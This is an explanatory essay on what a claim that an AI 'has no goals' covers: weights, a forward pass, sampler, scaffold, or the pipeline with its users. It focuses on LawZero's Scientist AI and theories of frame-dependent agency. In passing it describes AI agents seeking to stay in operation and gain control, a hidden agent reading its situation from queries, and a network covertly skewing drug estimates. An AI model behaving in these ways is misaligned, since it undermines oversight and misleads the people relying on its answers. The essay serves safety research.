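# Which part of an AI system a claim of "no goals" is about

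## The claim that an AI has no goals, and the systems it could describe

In AI safety, a no-goals claim is the statement that an AI system, or a named part of it, has no goals. People usually make this claim about designs they propose as safer alternatives to AI agents, which act on their own to complete tasks. A prominent example is Scientist AI, a design for a capable AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. It is being built by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025.

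Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that staying in operation and gaining control over the world help an agent achieve almost any other goal, so a capable agent may come to seek them even though nobody asked it to. A system with no goals would not have this reason to seek them, which is the motive for wanting one.

LawZero has worded the claim slightly differently for different readers. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as a highly intelligent system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for its formal safety case, promises honest predictions from an AI that does not pursue goals of its own. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without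 "hidden goals, hidden agendas". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article for the general public from November 2026, says Scientist AI has "no goals of its own, no memory of its own". The grammatical subject each time is "it" or "the system". But an AI that answers questions consists of several nested parts, and "it" could refer to any of them.

### From stored numbers to a doctor's decision

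Suppose a doctor asks an AI whether a new drug will work for a patient with a lung disease.

The innermost part is the weights, the numbers that training produces. Until someone asks about the drug, they sit in a file and compute nothing, but they already determine how the network would respond to any input, including every possible wording of the question.

A forward pass is one computation by the network from an input to an output. The network takes the question and any trial results the doctor attaches, and outputs the probability that the drug will work, say 0.62. An ordinary language model instead outputs a probability for each possible next word, so one pass gives only the probabilities for the first word of an answer.

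A language model needs a sampler to produce a whole answer. The sampler is the procedure that draws outputs from the network's probabilities. It picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until there is a paragraph about the drug. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) also separate the model from the sampler in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They hold that the language model as such outputs probabilities, and they count sampling among the "bells and whistles" around it.

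Most AI products surround the network with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that writes the network's queries, keeps records and determines what happens to the answers. The network, sampler, scaffold, memory and tools running together make up a pipeline. Given the doctor's question, a pipeline might search a registry of clinical trials, look up notes it stored on the patient last month, query the network in several ways, and then release or withhold an answer.

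The widest system the claim could describe is the pipeline together with its users. The doctor reads the output of 0.62, weighs it against the side effects and the patient's wishes, and decides whether to write a prescription. The doctor wants the patient to recover, so the claim that this system has no goals is false, whether or not the AI itself has any.

A boundary determines which parts belong to the system being described and which belong to its surroundings. There are five boundaries between the drug question and the prescription.

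### The parts of Scientist AI

Bengio and twelve co-authors set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their version had two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights each theory by its probability in light of those data. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right by averaging over what the theories predict:

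P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Say there are just two theories of the lung disease. One has a weight of 0.7 and gives the drug a 0.8 chance of working; the other has a weight of 0.3 and gives it a 0.2 chance. The average is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. With realistic numbers of theories nobody can compute the sum, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The name was ambiguous from the start: the 2025 paper allows "Scientist AI" to mean either the inference machine alone or both components together.

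In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rearranged the parts and put the Predictor at the core. The Predictor is the trained part of Scientist AI. It gives the probability that a statement y is true in a context x, written Q(y | x). It is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one query to the next. Its training data separate facts from reports of what people said. If a manufacturer claims in a brochure that its drug is effective, the data record that the manufacturer made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug works. The training is also consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of the Predictor's deployed answers never count for or against it.

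The Predictor works alongside a generator, also called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on a question, such as "inflammation is the main cause of this patient's symptoms". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system can average its answer over several sets of statements. A scaffold around both components decides what to release. Before releasing the 0.62, the scaffold can use the Predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause some specified harm. If releasing the number raises that risk by more than a set threshold compared with withholding it, the doctor receives a "no prediction" symbol instead.

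In their technical writing, Bengio and his co-authors are fairly precise about what they claim lacks goals. Their formal argument, including a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, is about the Predictor. They note that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, since a scaffold can also call an untrusted agent. Where a task needs agency, they would put it in audited scaffold code or in "external human processes", which include people like the doctor. LawZero's press release includes the same restriction further down the page, but the sentence in Be Giant has none. "No memory of its own" is right for a stateless Predictor but could easily be wrong for a pipeline whose scaffold keeps records.

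Even "the Predictor" can refer to more than the network's direct output. In the 2026 paper, Q(y | x) stands for the full prediction, whether it comes from a forward pass through the network or from using a sampler to average over statements that the Explainer proposed. LawZero holds the two components to different standards. Fornasiere and colleagues ask for strict neutrality only from the Predictor, or estimator. They accept that the Explainer, or generator, may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and rely on the estimator to catch them. So a claim about "the Predictor" can cover a prediction that the less neutral Explainer helped to produce by choosing which statements entered the average.

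All this is still a design. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

### What counts as a goal

LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system, from printing a number to running code) and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Winning and losing are both possible ends to a chess game, and a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. The researchers say that a classifier trained on log likelihood is not goal-directed.

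The reason for the second verdict is mathematical. A classifier assigns probabilities to labels, and training on log likelihood scores it by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct label. If drugs of a certain kind work in a fraction p of cases and the classifier always answers q, its average score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. With p = 0.62 the best answer is 0.62, and shading it in either direction costs points. Now suppose the designer counts every "works" case double. The best answer becomes 2p/(1 + p), about 0.77. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier weighted in this way does have a preference.

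Counting the skewed classifier's bias as a goal seems too broad for judging claims that an AI has no goals. The classifier leans toward "works", but it would lean just as far if the answer 0.77 caused the doctor to throw the drug away, because the effects of its answers don't influence what it outputs. Under a narrower definition, which separates bias from goals, a goal is a preference for some outcomes over others that shapes what a system outputs, so that the outputs would change if they led to different outcomes.

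A system whose goal is to get the drug prescribed reports 0.75 to a doctor who prescribes whenever the number is above 0.7, and 0.65 to a doctor who distrusts high numbers and prescribes only between 0.5 and 0.7. A system that only estimates reports 0.62 to both doctors.

The test needs care when a question is about the effects of its own answer. If a predictor is asked whether the doctor will prescribe the drug after seeing its prediction, it has to account for how the prediction will influence the doctor, even if it has no preference about the outcome. Its output then varies with the consequences, so a change in output is evidence of a goal only if a preference explains the change.

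The definition does not require consciousness. When Bengio writes that AI systems "seek" or "try", he is using shorthand for a mechanism, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight.

LawZero's chess engine and its classifier can be the same machine with the boundary drawn in different places. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights on some 15 billion of these estimates. Given a position and a move, each network assigns a probability to each of 128 bands of win percentage. The training loss was cross-entropy, or negative log likelihood, with slightly blurred labels. So each network is more or less the kind of classifier that LawZero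 calls free of goals.

The researchers made the network play chess by adding a rule that evaluates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected win percentage. With this rule, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching ahead through possible continuations. The rule contains no chess knowledge. If it chose the move with the lowest percentage instead, the same network would play to lose.

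If the system is only the network, its output is an estimate, which does not depend on what anyone does with it. If the system also includes the rule, its output is a move. The same capture wins in one position and loses in another, and the player tends to make it where it wins. Most of the skill is in the weights, but the preference for winning over losing comes from a line of code outside them. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which they think are not goal-directed as predictors of text but easily become so through scaffolding or further training.

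Other researchers define goals differently, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is also contested what drives, if any, a language model has. Rajcic and Søgaard sort accounts of goals into behavioural and mechanistic ones. On a behavioural account, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is choosing the best route to the cheese" predicts its turns. On a mechanistic account, the goal is something inside the system. Researchers can look for it by, for example, training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two methods to study one agent.

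Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both. In a maze without cheese, every route is as good as any other, so a mouse that wanders at random looks like an optimal cheese-seeker. If there is cheese, it is hard to tell whether the mouse wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it only reflects how well some formal model fits the system.

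All of these positions leave open which part of the AI system the claim is about. Anyone who runs a behavioural test must first decide which output counts as the decision: the network's numerical output, the sampler's words or the answer that the scaffold releases. A probe reads activations, so it would miss a preference that exists only in the surrounding code, like the rule that picks the highest-valued chess move. Even on Rajcic and Søgaard's sceptical view, a formal model fits or fails to fit a particular system, and someone must specify which system that is.

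The chess player needed one added rule, and a predictor like Scientist AI might need little more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having outside code carry out the answers. How, in general, does a larger system come to have a goal that the part inside it lacks? LawZero's designers try to keep Scientist AI from having goals, and they also restrict what it can do. Does taking away a system's means of action remove its goals, or only stop it from acting on them?

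## Why a statement about goals needs a stated boundary

Whether the chess AI had a goal depended on whether the rule that picks the highest-valued move counted as part of it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar is true of every system. They work in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error, and they define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. In their view, an observer can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes and the system does not settle.

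### Four choices and a thermostat

Abel and colleagues list four conditions for agency, largely following earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An observer must make a choice before checking any of these conditions.

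The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be unclear. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action can be just as unclear. A wall moves when a wrecking ball knocks it down, but it would be odd to call the wall the source of the movement. To settle such cases, an observer has to choose which causes to include in the analysis. Goals are harder still, because every behaviour is ideal for some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C is perfect if that is the goal, and if every outcome is worth zero, anything a system does is optimal. So the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Adaptation also needs a standard. A fixed rule that gives one answer in summer and another in winter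 is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues point out that the boundary of a thermostat can be drawn in several places. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the air warms. When the room is colder than the temperature set on the dial, say 20 °C, the strip touches a contact and closes a circuit, and the furnace runs until the strip bends away.

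If the boundary goes around the metal strip alone, what is inside it has no goal. The only output is the strip's shape. The air supplies the heat that bends the strip, so the strip is hardly more the source of its own movement than the falling wall is. Nothing in the strip corresponds to 20 °C, because the dial sets the distance to the contact, and the same strip could move the needle of a thermometer. The strip responds to temperature, but it would bend by the same amount whatever effect the bending had.

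The whole device, with its dial and contact, is a harder case. The hypothesis that it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C predicts very well the signal it sends to turn the furnace on or off. If somebody opens a window, the device keeps the furnace on for longer. But Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The device would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room colder. An observer who counts the response to the open window as adaptation can say that the device has a goal, but one who requires it to cope with the altered heater will say that it has none. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists a thermostat's heating and cooling as fixed behaviour that follows temperature thresholds.

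It is also unclear what the thermostat's goal would be about. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow, and they conclude that the environment partly defines what a goal is. A candle under the thermostat would keep the furnace off while the rest of the room got cold, so the goal might be about the temperature of the room or only that of the thermostat's metal strip.

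If the boundary also includes the furnace and the room, the weather and the fuel supply are left outside. The furnace produces the heat, so the source of the action is internal, and when cold air comes in through a window, the system brings its own temperature back to 20 °C. The case for a goal is strongest with this boundary. The altered heater is no longer an objection, because the heater is part of this system and altering it produces a different system instead of placing the old one in a different world. A system with a goal would change its outputs if they led to different outcomes, and the boundary determines what is an output and what is an outcome.

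The heating works the same way under all three descriptions. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work, but they can draw on an earlier example with exact numbers to support their point about the boundary.

### One algorithm with two guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from programs that learn to play Atari video games. These programs usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. A researcher can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. The program runs identically either way, but some theoretical results about it change.

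Jiang's smallest example has two contexts, A and B, that occur equally often. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only possible estimate of the reward is 0.5 in either context. Merging A and B into a single context, where the action gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, makes no difference to the learning algorithm, because it only compares its estimate with the rewards in its data. In both versions it computes (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 for each reward of 1 and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 for each reward of 0, and then takes the only action there is.

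A standard theorem gives a minimum for what the learner will earn on average:

average payment ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the best average any strategy could earn, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from imperfect fitting, which Jiang sets to 0. ε_approx is the average squared gap between the best available estimate and the true expected payment in each context.

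With separate contexts, the true values are 1 and 0. The estimate is off by 0.5 for both, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no payment is below 0. With the contexts merged, the true expected payment is 0.5, the estimate is exact, and the guarantee rises to 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

Jiang calls a statement boundary-dependent if it can change in this way, and boundary-invariant if it cannot. The average reward that a fixed strategy earns from the usual starting conditions is boundary-invariant, because anyone can measure it by running the strategy many times, without deciding where the agent ends. The best possible strategy is boundary-dependent. In a game of guessing the roll of a simulated die, a player who sees only the screen will be right one time in six at best, but a player who also sees the state of the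 computer's random number generator can win every time. Jiang also showed that demonstrations from an expert who observes more than the learner can be completely useless to the learner. In the die game, the expert's winning guesses would look random to a learner who sees only the screen.

Whether a claim of "no goals" is true depends on what is inside the system's boundary. Moving the chess rule across that boundary doesn't change any move on the board, but it changes whether "the system has no goals" is true. Claiming that no boundary contains a goal would not avoid the problem, because the widest boundary includes users like the doctor, who have goals.

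Unlike claims about goals, claims about harm don't depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The number of patients who die after their doctor consults an AI is the same under any boundary. A safety argument that starts from "the Predictor has no goals" and ends with "using it is unlikely to cause harm" therefore has to move from a boundary-dependent statement to an invariant one, and its intermediate steps must account for everything outside the Predictor. Jiang does not want theorists to give up boundary-dependent analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to handle mathematically. A no-goals claim can also be useful, as long as its boundary is stated.

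### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues proposed a more exact test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as an agent could, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

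The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is. The mouse should also switch direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

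The researchers turned such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither. They proved that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally. But the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model contains the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the analyst leaves out correctness instead. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives a simpler case. When Mr Jones's lawn sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he may still be able to walk around his garden.

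A safety analysis can reach the wrong conclusion because of the variables it uses. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic is much like the chess network, and the actor is like the one rule that made that network a player. An analyst who models the critic as the only agent, and the actor as machinery around it, will find that the critic's objective is accurate estimation and may conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect because the actor and critic together steer toward reward. An analyst can avoid the mistake by modelling them as two agents, or more coarsely as one.

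The answer also depends on whether the process that created a system counts as part of it. The finished thermostat does not adapt to the altered heater, but designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. So on this definition the thermostat is an agent only if its design process is included. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A policy from reinforcement learning stays fixed after training and in general would not change if its actions began to have different effects, so it is not an agent. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process as a whole is an agent. They think the wider boundary is often more relevant for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

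Kenton and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Everitt and co-authors for safer recommendation systems. The recommender would choose content using clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such user models from data on past clicks. If people started to respond differently to recommended content, the data would change, then the user model, and then the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, even though a diagram of the finished product might not show it.

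A network with fixed weights can still have goals, in the sense of a preference that shapes its outputs. If each query describes how the doctor reacts to numbers, a network that promotes a drug can give two doctors different numbers with the same weights and policy, because the inputs differ. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt.

LawZero uses consequence-invariant training to try to make the no-goals claim hold at the wider boundary too. Whatever effects the Predictor's answers would have once deployed, this training produces the same Predictor, unless someone later retrains it on those effects.

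### Is agency only a matter of perspective?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They would look instead at how a system processes information. Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs matter, but their rules are fixed. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity, and Kagan and colleagues hold that only these systems can be agents.

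A statement about goals can be relative to a boundary and still be objective, just as velocity is relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone can check either figure. Likewise, once someone specifies the boundary, it is a matter of fact whether the outputs that cross it would change if those outputs led to different outcomes.

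The comparison with velocity has limits. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, here by adding 100 km/h, but nobody has a similar rule for goals. Also, only some of the choices that Abel and colleagues put into a frame resemble a choice of coordinates. Choosing where to draw the boundary does, but choosing what counts as a meaningful goal is more like deciding what the word "velocity" should mean. Two people who decide that differently may just be talking about different properties. Defining "goal" at the outset can settle most of that, but people still have to say which system they mean.

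Kagan and colleagues' classification also needs a boundary. They classify a system by the highest-order processing it contains, so adding parts can raise its class. A network with fixed weights follows fixed rules, but the network together with its training process changes its rules, which would put it in Class III. They list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II as feedback systems, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for much the same on/off control. Perhaps the difference is that the feedback runs through the room, which is part of the system only if the boundary includes it.

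*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also objects that if an outside agent must define the difference between a system and its environment, then a further agent must define that agent, and so on without end. This would be a serious problem for a theory of how agents come into existence, but it matters less for describing them. Similarly, a train moves whether or not anyone has chosen a frame of reference, and people need the frame only to state the train's speed.

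### Choosing a boundary

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that the choice could depend on how useful the frame is for prediction or explanation. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it does. By this standard, the thermostat's metal strip is a poor unit to attribute a goal to, and the chess player is a good one, because we can predict its moves by assuming it will play the move most likely to win.

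The usefulness of attributing a goal to a system depends on who is predicting its behaviour. Attributing a goal to a thermostat might help a tenant, but it doesn't help an engineer with the wiring diagram. A description that has worked so far can also fail in new situations, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most. Kenton and colleagues make a related criticism of a proposal to call something an agent when its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. The proposal is based only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe may qualify as an agent.

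A more formal option is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside adds no information about the inside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

MacDermott and colleagues give skin and a cell wall as examples of a Markov blanket, a boundary that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. When a doctor asks a stateless network with known, fixed weights about a patient, the query and the answer form such a blanket. The patient's condition affects the computation only through what the doctor types, so someone who has the query can work out the network's internal activity without examining the patient.

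This criterion is precise, but it allows too many boundaries. A pipeline can have a blanket made up of its messages and tool connections, and the network inside it has its own blanket, just as cells do inside a body. The criterion can expose a badly drawn boundary, such as one that treats a program as self-contained although it shares a memory file with other programs, but it does not determine which of the remaining boundaries a safety claim should be about.

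Kenton and colleagues advise analysts to choose variables that represent their concerns and that they know how to measure and change. That favours the deployed unit, which in a hospital would be the whole pipeline in the version the doctors use. This pipeline is what affects the patients, and testers can run it, vary what its answers lead to and see whether the answers change. But a claim about it soon goes out of date, because an update that adds a tool creates a new unit. The claim also doesn't cover a different pipeline that another company builds with the same weights. A claim about the network's weights applies to every product that uses them, but covers less of what each product does. For reassuring the public, the deployed unit seems the best default, and a claim about the network can be part of the evidence.

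The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition of a general-purpose AI model does not mention objectives. It requires that the model can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can integrate it into other systems. Under Recital 97, in *AI Act Documents*, a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

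The Act's term "objectives" covers more than goals. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give optimising a cost function, a probability or a cumulative reward as examples of explicit objectives. Implicit objectives are goals that people can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. A classifier trained on log likelihood has an explicit objective, but no goal. LawZero could therefore release Scientist AI as an AI system with objectives under the Act and claim, without contradiction, that it has no goals.

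The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The guidelines cover both a building phase and a use phase, but don't require every element of the definition to be present in both. Like Kenton and colleagues, the Commission includes the process that creates a system in its description of the system.

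The legal line between model and system is a poor guide to where goals begin. Adding a user interface can be enough to turn a model into a system, even if the interface is only a text box, which adds no preference for one outcome over another. A rule that picks the best chess move does add such a preference, but a developer could build that rule into the network's last layer, making it part of the model.

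## The weights and a single forward pass

A chess program's preference for winning may come from code outside its network, or a developer may have built it into the network. To find out whether a network has goals of its own, it makes sense to start with the two narrowest systems that a claim of "no goals" could describe. These are the weights, which are stored in a file, and a single forward pass, which turns one input into one output.

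### A file and a sleeping student

The simplest argument that weights have no goals is that a file does nothing. Between queries, the weights are a list of numbers on a disk and produce no outputs that a preference could influence.

Every file is inert while it sits on a disk. If a company trained an AI agent to defraud pensioners, its stored weights would be as inert as those of Scientist AI. If goals require activity, the claim that stored weights have no goals is always true, and it doesn't rule out any behavior when somebody runs them.

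People usually attribute goals more generously than that. A medical student who wants to become a surgeon still wants it while she is asleep and not thinking about surgery. If someone woke her and offered her a place in an operating theatre, she would take it. Philosophers call this a standing desire, as opposed to an occurrent desire, which is on a person's mind at the time. On a common view, a standing desire is a disposition, a stable tendency to respond in certain ways when the occasion arises. Fragility is also a disposition, and a glass has it even if nobody ever drops it.

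Desires don't seem to depend on continuous brain activity, which a sleeping person has and a file of weights lacks. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, and patients who recover still want what they wanted before. Presumably the structure of the brain preserved their desires, and the weights are the closest thing a network has to that structure. Even a writer wary of attributing mental states to language models can accept that weights store dispositions. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) restates the remark that ChatGPT "thinks" something in literal terms, saying that its weights "predispose it to emit" a certain string in response to a certain prompt.

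If goals can be dispositions, the claim that a network has no goals means that there is no outcome it would favour across the inputs it might receive. That claim could be false even when the network isn't running. If it is true, it holds for every product that runs the network on those inputs. This reading also makes the claim much harder to establish, because nobody can try every input.

Not every disposition involving goals is a standing goal. Depending on the prompt, a language model can continue a dialogue as a salesman who wants to close a deal or as a customer who wants to get away. That is more like a student who could be talked into a career in surgery than one who already wants it. A standing goal in the weights would favour the same outcome across many prompts, including prompts that don't ask for it. For example, a network might skew its estimates for one manufacturer's drug in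 whichever direction makes a prescription more likely, no matter who asks. LawZero needs to rule out this kind of disposition, and the fact that files are inert does not help.

### The bare language model

A forward pass is the smallest thing a network can be said to do. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known argument for treating a language model on its own as passive, even when it is running. The paper separates the "bare-bones" model, meaning the architecture and trained weights, from the products that companies build around it. Shanahan argues that if a user asks the bare model who first walked on the Moon, it really answers the question of which words are likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. But knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world, and for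 the bare model the two cases are alike. Shanahan compares the model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge without believing any of it.

Some readers took this to mean that chatbots are just next-word predictors and so can't have beliefs. In his 2024 note, Shanahan rejects that interpretation and regrets some of his wording. He asks when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief" and takes no position on what language models ultimately are. He still holds that the bare model is a function that takes a sequence of words and returns probabilities for the next one, and that it "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system".

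He then considers larger systems. Adding a loop that samples words and another that takes turns with a user makes a simple chatbot, which at least has behaviour to describe but cannot walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. Image input, web access and a robot body each make the word "belief" more appropriate, because each brings the system closer to creatures that look at the world and adjust what they do.

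Shanahan writes about belief, but the argument extends fairly naturally to goals, which also serve to explain behaviour. However, it shows less about goals than it may seem to, because an entirely passive function can still determine which outcome a larger system pursues. Suppose a book lists the move most likely to win for every possible chess position. The book does nothing until somebody opens it, but a person who looks up each position and plays the listed move will play to win, even without understanding chess. If the book listed the worst moves instead, the same person would play to lose.

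It would be strange to say the book has a goal. It is a record of good moves, and somebody else's preference for winning went into compiling it. Whether a network is different depends on how it arrives at its moves.

### Does a goal need a memory?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a goal-directed system must make an arbitrary choice of what to value, and so goal-directedness "requires a persistent state to keep track of that choice". If this is right, a network that keeps nothing between queries cannot be goal-directed. The paper therefore has each query to Scientist AI start a "fresh instance", and two identical queries get the same result.

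A chess network that chooses moves from the current position alone can still favour winning at every move, even if its working memory is wiped after each one. It doesn't need that memory because the board shows the current state of the game. If the network won a rook on move 12, it doesn't have to remember this on move 13, since the rook is missing from the board.

The premise conflates two requirements, both of which a stateless network can meet. The choice of what to value must be stored somewhere, and the weights can store it because they stay the same from one query to the next. Something must also track progress toward the goal, and the network's surroundings can do that.

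The same paper comes close to accepting this. It describes a chess network that "instantly proposes a move" as an example of implicit planning, and its example of a goal-directed system is a chess-playing AI. It also warns that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the contents of a question, and it proposes either leaving the AI out of the question or stipulating that the AI is cut off from the world. This precaution is useful only if a query can carry state.

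Statelessness has a drawback, which Ruoss and colleagues ran into when their chess networks played on Lichess. A chess game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, but the networks could not detect repetitions because their input described the current position and almost nothing of the game so far. The researchers had to add an external check, which scored a move as a 50% chance of winning if it would make a position occur for the third time.

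The networks also sometimes failed to finish games they were winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. With no record of its earlier moves, the program could switch from one winning plan to another, and it sometimes drew or even lost. For the version that earned the grandmaster-level rating, the researchers added another fix. When the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice.

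Only the repetition problem comes purely from a lack of memory. The dithering also depended on ties in the move ratings. If the data had rated faster checkmates above slower ones, a program that always took the top-rated move would have come closer to mate every turn without remembering anything. Removing memory makes it harder to pursue a goal when the input hides something important or several routes look equally good. It is much less of a hindrance when the input is complete, as it might be if a doctor pasted a patient's whole history into each question.

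Statelessness also does not stop separate queries from pushing toward the same outcome. If the weights favour one company's drug, a thousand fresh instances will favour it without communicating. Statelessness does allow a form of inspection, because anything one query passes to the next has to travel through text that people can read or through the outside world.

A "stateless" Predictor would forget everything between queries, but it could still make many passes within one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the Predictor as a neural network with "some extra apparatus around it", in the style of a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes to reason step by step.

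### What one pass works out on a chessboard

The result about grandmaster-level chess is weaker evidence about a single pass than it first appears, because the player that reached a rating of 2895 ran its network once for every legal move, about 30 times per position, and the rule outside the network compared the results. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that choose in one pass, using behavioural cloning, which means imitating an expert's choices, here Stockfish's. For each position, these networks output a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. Among small versions with 9 million weights, the cloned network solved 65.7% of chess puzzles and the move-rating network solved 83.3%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since the cloned network learned from about 530 million positions and the move-rating network from 15.3 billion rated moves.

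Memorisation can't explain these scores, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The networks had learned something general about which moves are good. Experiments on a network's internals are needed to tell whether it computes where a move leads or is just very good at recognising what good moves look like, because the scores are consistent with both.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes such experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally combines a network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. It uses one forward pass per move and, by their measurement, still has a Lichess rating above 2600.

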